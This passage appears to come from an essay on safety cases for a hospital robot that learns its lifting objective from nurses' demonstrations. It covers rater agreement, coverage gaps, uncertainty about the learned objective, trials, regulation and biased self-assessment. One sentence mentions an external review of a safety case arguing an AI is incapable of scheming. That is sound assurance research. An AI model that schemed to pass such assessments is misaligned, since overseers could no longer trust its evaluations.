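A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so this is less impressive than 90% sounds. The disagreements could also be concentrated in one kind of patient. If 20 of the patients are heavy and all ten disagreements are about them, the nurses agree on only half of the heavy patients. The maker should therefore report agreement for each kind of patient.

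If half of the nurses want w to be 0.3 and the other half want 1.5, pooling their recordings might produce a w of about 0.9, which none of them wants. A bound on regret would then mean very little, since regret is measured against one true reward function. The hospital would have to decide which nurses to follow, and that decision is a written requirement.

Discussing disputed cases seems to work better than voting. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal disease in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three specialists resolved their disagreements by adjudication instead of majority vote. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA asks makers who rely on clinicians' judgements to explain how they combined those judgements and how much the clinicians varied. The same information would be just as useful for recorded lifts.

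The maker also has to find the poor demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues found that people give them even on small computer tasks. The maker can estimate how many slip through by planting some. Suppose the maker adds ten deliberately poor lifts, staged with volunteers, to 100 real recordings. Reviewers who don't know which are which catch eight of the ten and reject 12 of the real recordings. If they catch 80% of poor lifts, about 15 of the real recordings were poor and three of those remain. But ten planted lifts are too few for a precise estimate. The reviewers' true catch rate could be as low as 44%, in which case about 15 poor recordings remain.

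The maker should keep the rejected recordings, with the reasons for rejecting them, because they may include the only examples of a nurse catching a patient who slips.

The weakest point of the first claim is that agreement doesn't prove competence, because nurses who trained together can share a bad habit. The claim could fail if physiotherapists from another hospital judged the lifts unsafe, or if medical records showed that these nurses' patients suffer more skin tears than other patients.

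### What did the nurses never show?

Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Their example of a road-sign detector shows how quickly completeness becomes difficult, since 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations.

The lifting robot might face four patient weight ranges, an injury on the left, right or neither side, patients who are calm, confused or unconscious, two kinds of bed, and lifts in two directions. That makes 144 combinations, and 25 recordings can cover at most 17% of them.

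The maker doesn't need a recording of every combination. The bed may not matter if the same w applies to everyone, but a broken left hip certainly does. For each gap in the recordings, the maker could exclude the situation from use, write a rule for it, ask nurses to compare possible lifts, or explain why the existing recordings still apply. The list of gaps belongs at the front of the record, because an assessor can't see what is missing by watching the recordings.

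A large data set can have obvious gaps too. Hawkins and colleagues mention a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that was trained on data in which 93.6% of the patients were men. Under the EU's AI Act, the data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the provider must look for gaps.

The coverage claim depends most on choosing the right features to vary. If nobody thought of plaster casts, the maker could record all 144 combinations and still have no example of a patient with a leg in plaster. Nurses would lift such a patient differently, so having even one on the ward would make the claim false.

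### Could the remaining uncertainty hurt a patient?

The maker doesn't have to find the exact value of w, only to show that every remaining value leads to an acceptable lift.

With w anywhere between 1.2 and 1.8, the robot lifts a patient fast if a fast lift would produce a pressure below 2.2, and slowly if it would produce one above 3.3. The exact value of w within this range affects only how the robot lifts patients in between. If medical evidence shows that a pressure of 3.3 doesn't injure even frail patients, the uncertainty about w affects comfort but not safety. This argument is strong because it relies on a physical fact about patients, which the maker can check without knowing exactly what the nurses prefer.

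Like a regret bound, this argument assumes that the list of features is complete. An assessor could defeat the argument by finding a reward function that fits all the recordings but includes a feature missing from the list, and under which the robot's lifts are harmful.

The maker of a robot that only copies nurses would have to drop this argument and rely much more on trials and written limits.

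### Limits, trials and later teaching

The evidence for the last three claims is more familiar to engineers.

| Claim | Main evidence | Weakest assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules limit the known hazards | A hazard log, and failure-rate calculations for separate safety functions | The log includes every serious hazard | The robot injures a patient while obeying every limit, for example by lifting on the side of a broken hip |
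| Trials support the claimed failure rate | Lifts of randomly chosen patients, separate tests of difficult cases, and a definition of failure written in advance | Future patients and staff will resemble those in the trials | Too many failures, or a change to the robot after the trials |
| Later teaching stays within approved limits | An approved change plan, a log of every update, and comparisons with the original version | The tests would reveal changes in situations that the new recordings don't include | A ward teaches the robot outside the plan, or a supplier changes the base model |

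For the written rules, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates for hazard analysis and for a monitor on a learned component. But a template can't include a hazard that nobody has thought of. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI tool for prostate cancer whose developers had to redo their hazard analysis once it was in use, because the tool could detect the cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

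The trial claim is the easiest to invalidate with a single event. One serious injury in 299 lifts would raise the 95% upper limit on the injury rate from 1% to 1.6%, so the maker could no longer claim a limit of 1%.

Ribeiro and colleagues would treat a retrained model in a safety-critical role as new and certify it again, because retraining can change what the model does in any situation. That seems right for a neural network that copies nurses, but it is probably too strict for a robot whose only change is from w = 1.5 to w = 1.4. An assessor can work out exactly which patients that change will give a different lift.

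### Which parts do existing rules require?

Paterson and colleagues note that some standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. The middle column below lists what existing rules and guidance require or recommend. The items in the right column are inferences from research on learned objectives, and the rules covered here do not specifically require them.

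| Part of the case | Existing rules and guidance | Inferred from the research |
|---|---|---|
| The nurses' competence and agreement | FDA draft guidance recommends describing how clinicians set a reference standard and how much they varied | The same evidence for demonstrations, with agreement for each kind of patient and planted poor lifts |
| Coverage | The AI Act's data rules, from August 2028, if the robot is high-risk | A list of situations that the nurses never showed, with a decision about each |
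| Remaining uncertainty | No specific rule | Proof that every plausible objective leads to acceptable lifts |
| Written limits | EU medical-device and machinery law require makers to assess and control risks | An extra rule wherever only the learned objective prevents an injury |
| Trials | EU medical-device law requires a clinical evaluation, and the FDA can ask for test data | Separate results for random patients and for cases where the objective is most likely to be wrong |
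| Later teaching | An authorised FDA plan binds the maker, and EU machinery law limits what a safety function can learn | A separate limit on changes to the objective |

The largest gap is in the third row. A maker could satisfy the existing rules without calculating which other objectives fit the same recordings.

### Can an assessor trust a case that the maker wrote?

The maker writes the safety case and wants the robot to pass. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this as motivated reasoning and warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

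The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance plane. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts the findings of Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of one over Afghanistan in September 2006. Leaking fuel met a hot pipe and caught fire, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturers had spent four years on a safety case that left 40% of the risks open or badly controlled, including the fatal one. None of the crews or engineers at the fleet's base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed.

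The inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The maker of a lifting robot could easily make the same mistake after thousands of uneventful lifts of light patients.

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short and give front-line staff a major role in writing them. A learned robot's case will be hard to keep short. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's emergency braking system, notes that AMLAS alone produces 34 items of evidence. Haddon-Cave quotes a sensible compromise from an earlier rail inquiry, that the safety case need only explain the methods and point to the details.

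Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, has also criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias. Wilkinson, in *Review of "The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation"*, replies that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much effort into challenging the cases they receive. He helped to set up both systems, so he is not a neutral judge, but he agrees with Leveson that few rigorous studies have tested whether safety cases work. Such testing is difficult because major accidents are rare and have many causes. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the claim that safety cases help companies identify hazards. In healthcare, Sujan et al. (2016) also noted the lack of evidence and the complaint that safety cases encourage box-ticking.

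An independent assessor helps only if the assessor looks for flaws in the argument itself. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the independent assessor that UL 4600 requires can work for the maker and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Haddon-Cave criticized audits like this for examining the process and not the substance. To look for ways the lifting robot could hurt someone, the hospital should want an outside engineer and some nurses who gave no demonstrations.

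Engineers call a fact or doubt that undermines part of a safety case a "defeater". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that reviewers who search for defeaters without a system can be prone to confirmation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such system. Two reviewers each examined every step in a different branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The wider review found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters.

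Reviewers also need to record the problems they find. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that describes each problem, its source and every part of the argument it affects. Suppose a nurse reports that four of the six recordings of heavy patients came from one short-staffed night shift. The card would cite the nurse and the staffing rota. It would also show how the problem affects three parts of the argument: the nurses may have been hurrying, the recordings cover fewer normal lifts than the maker thought, and the estimate of w may be too low.
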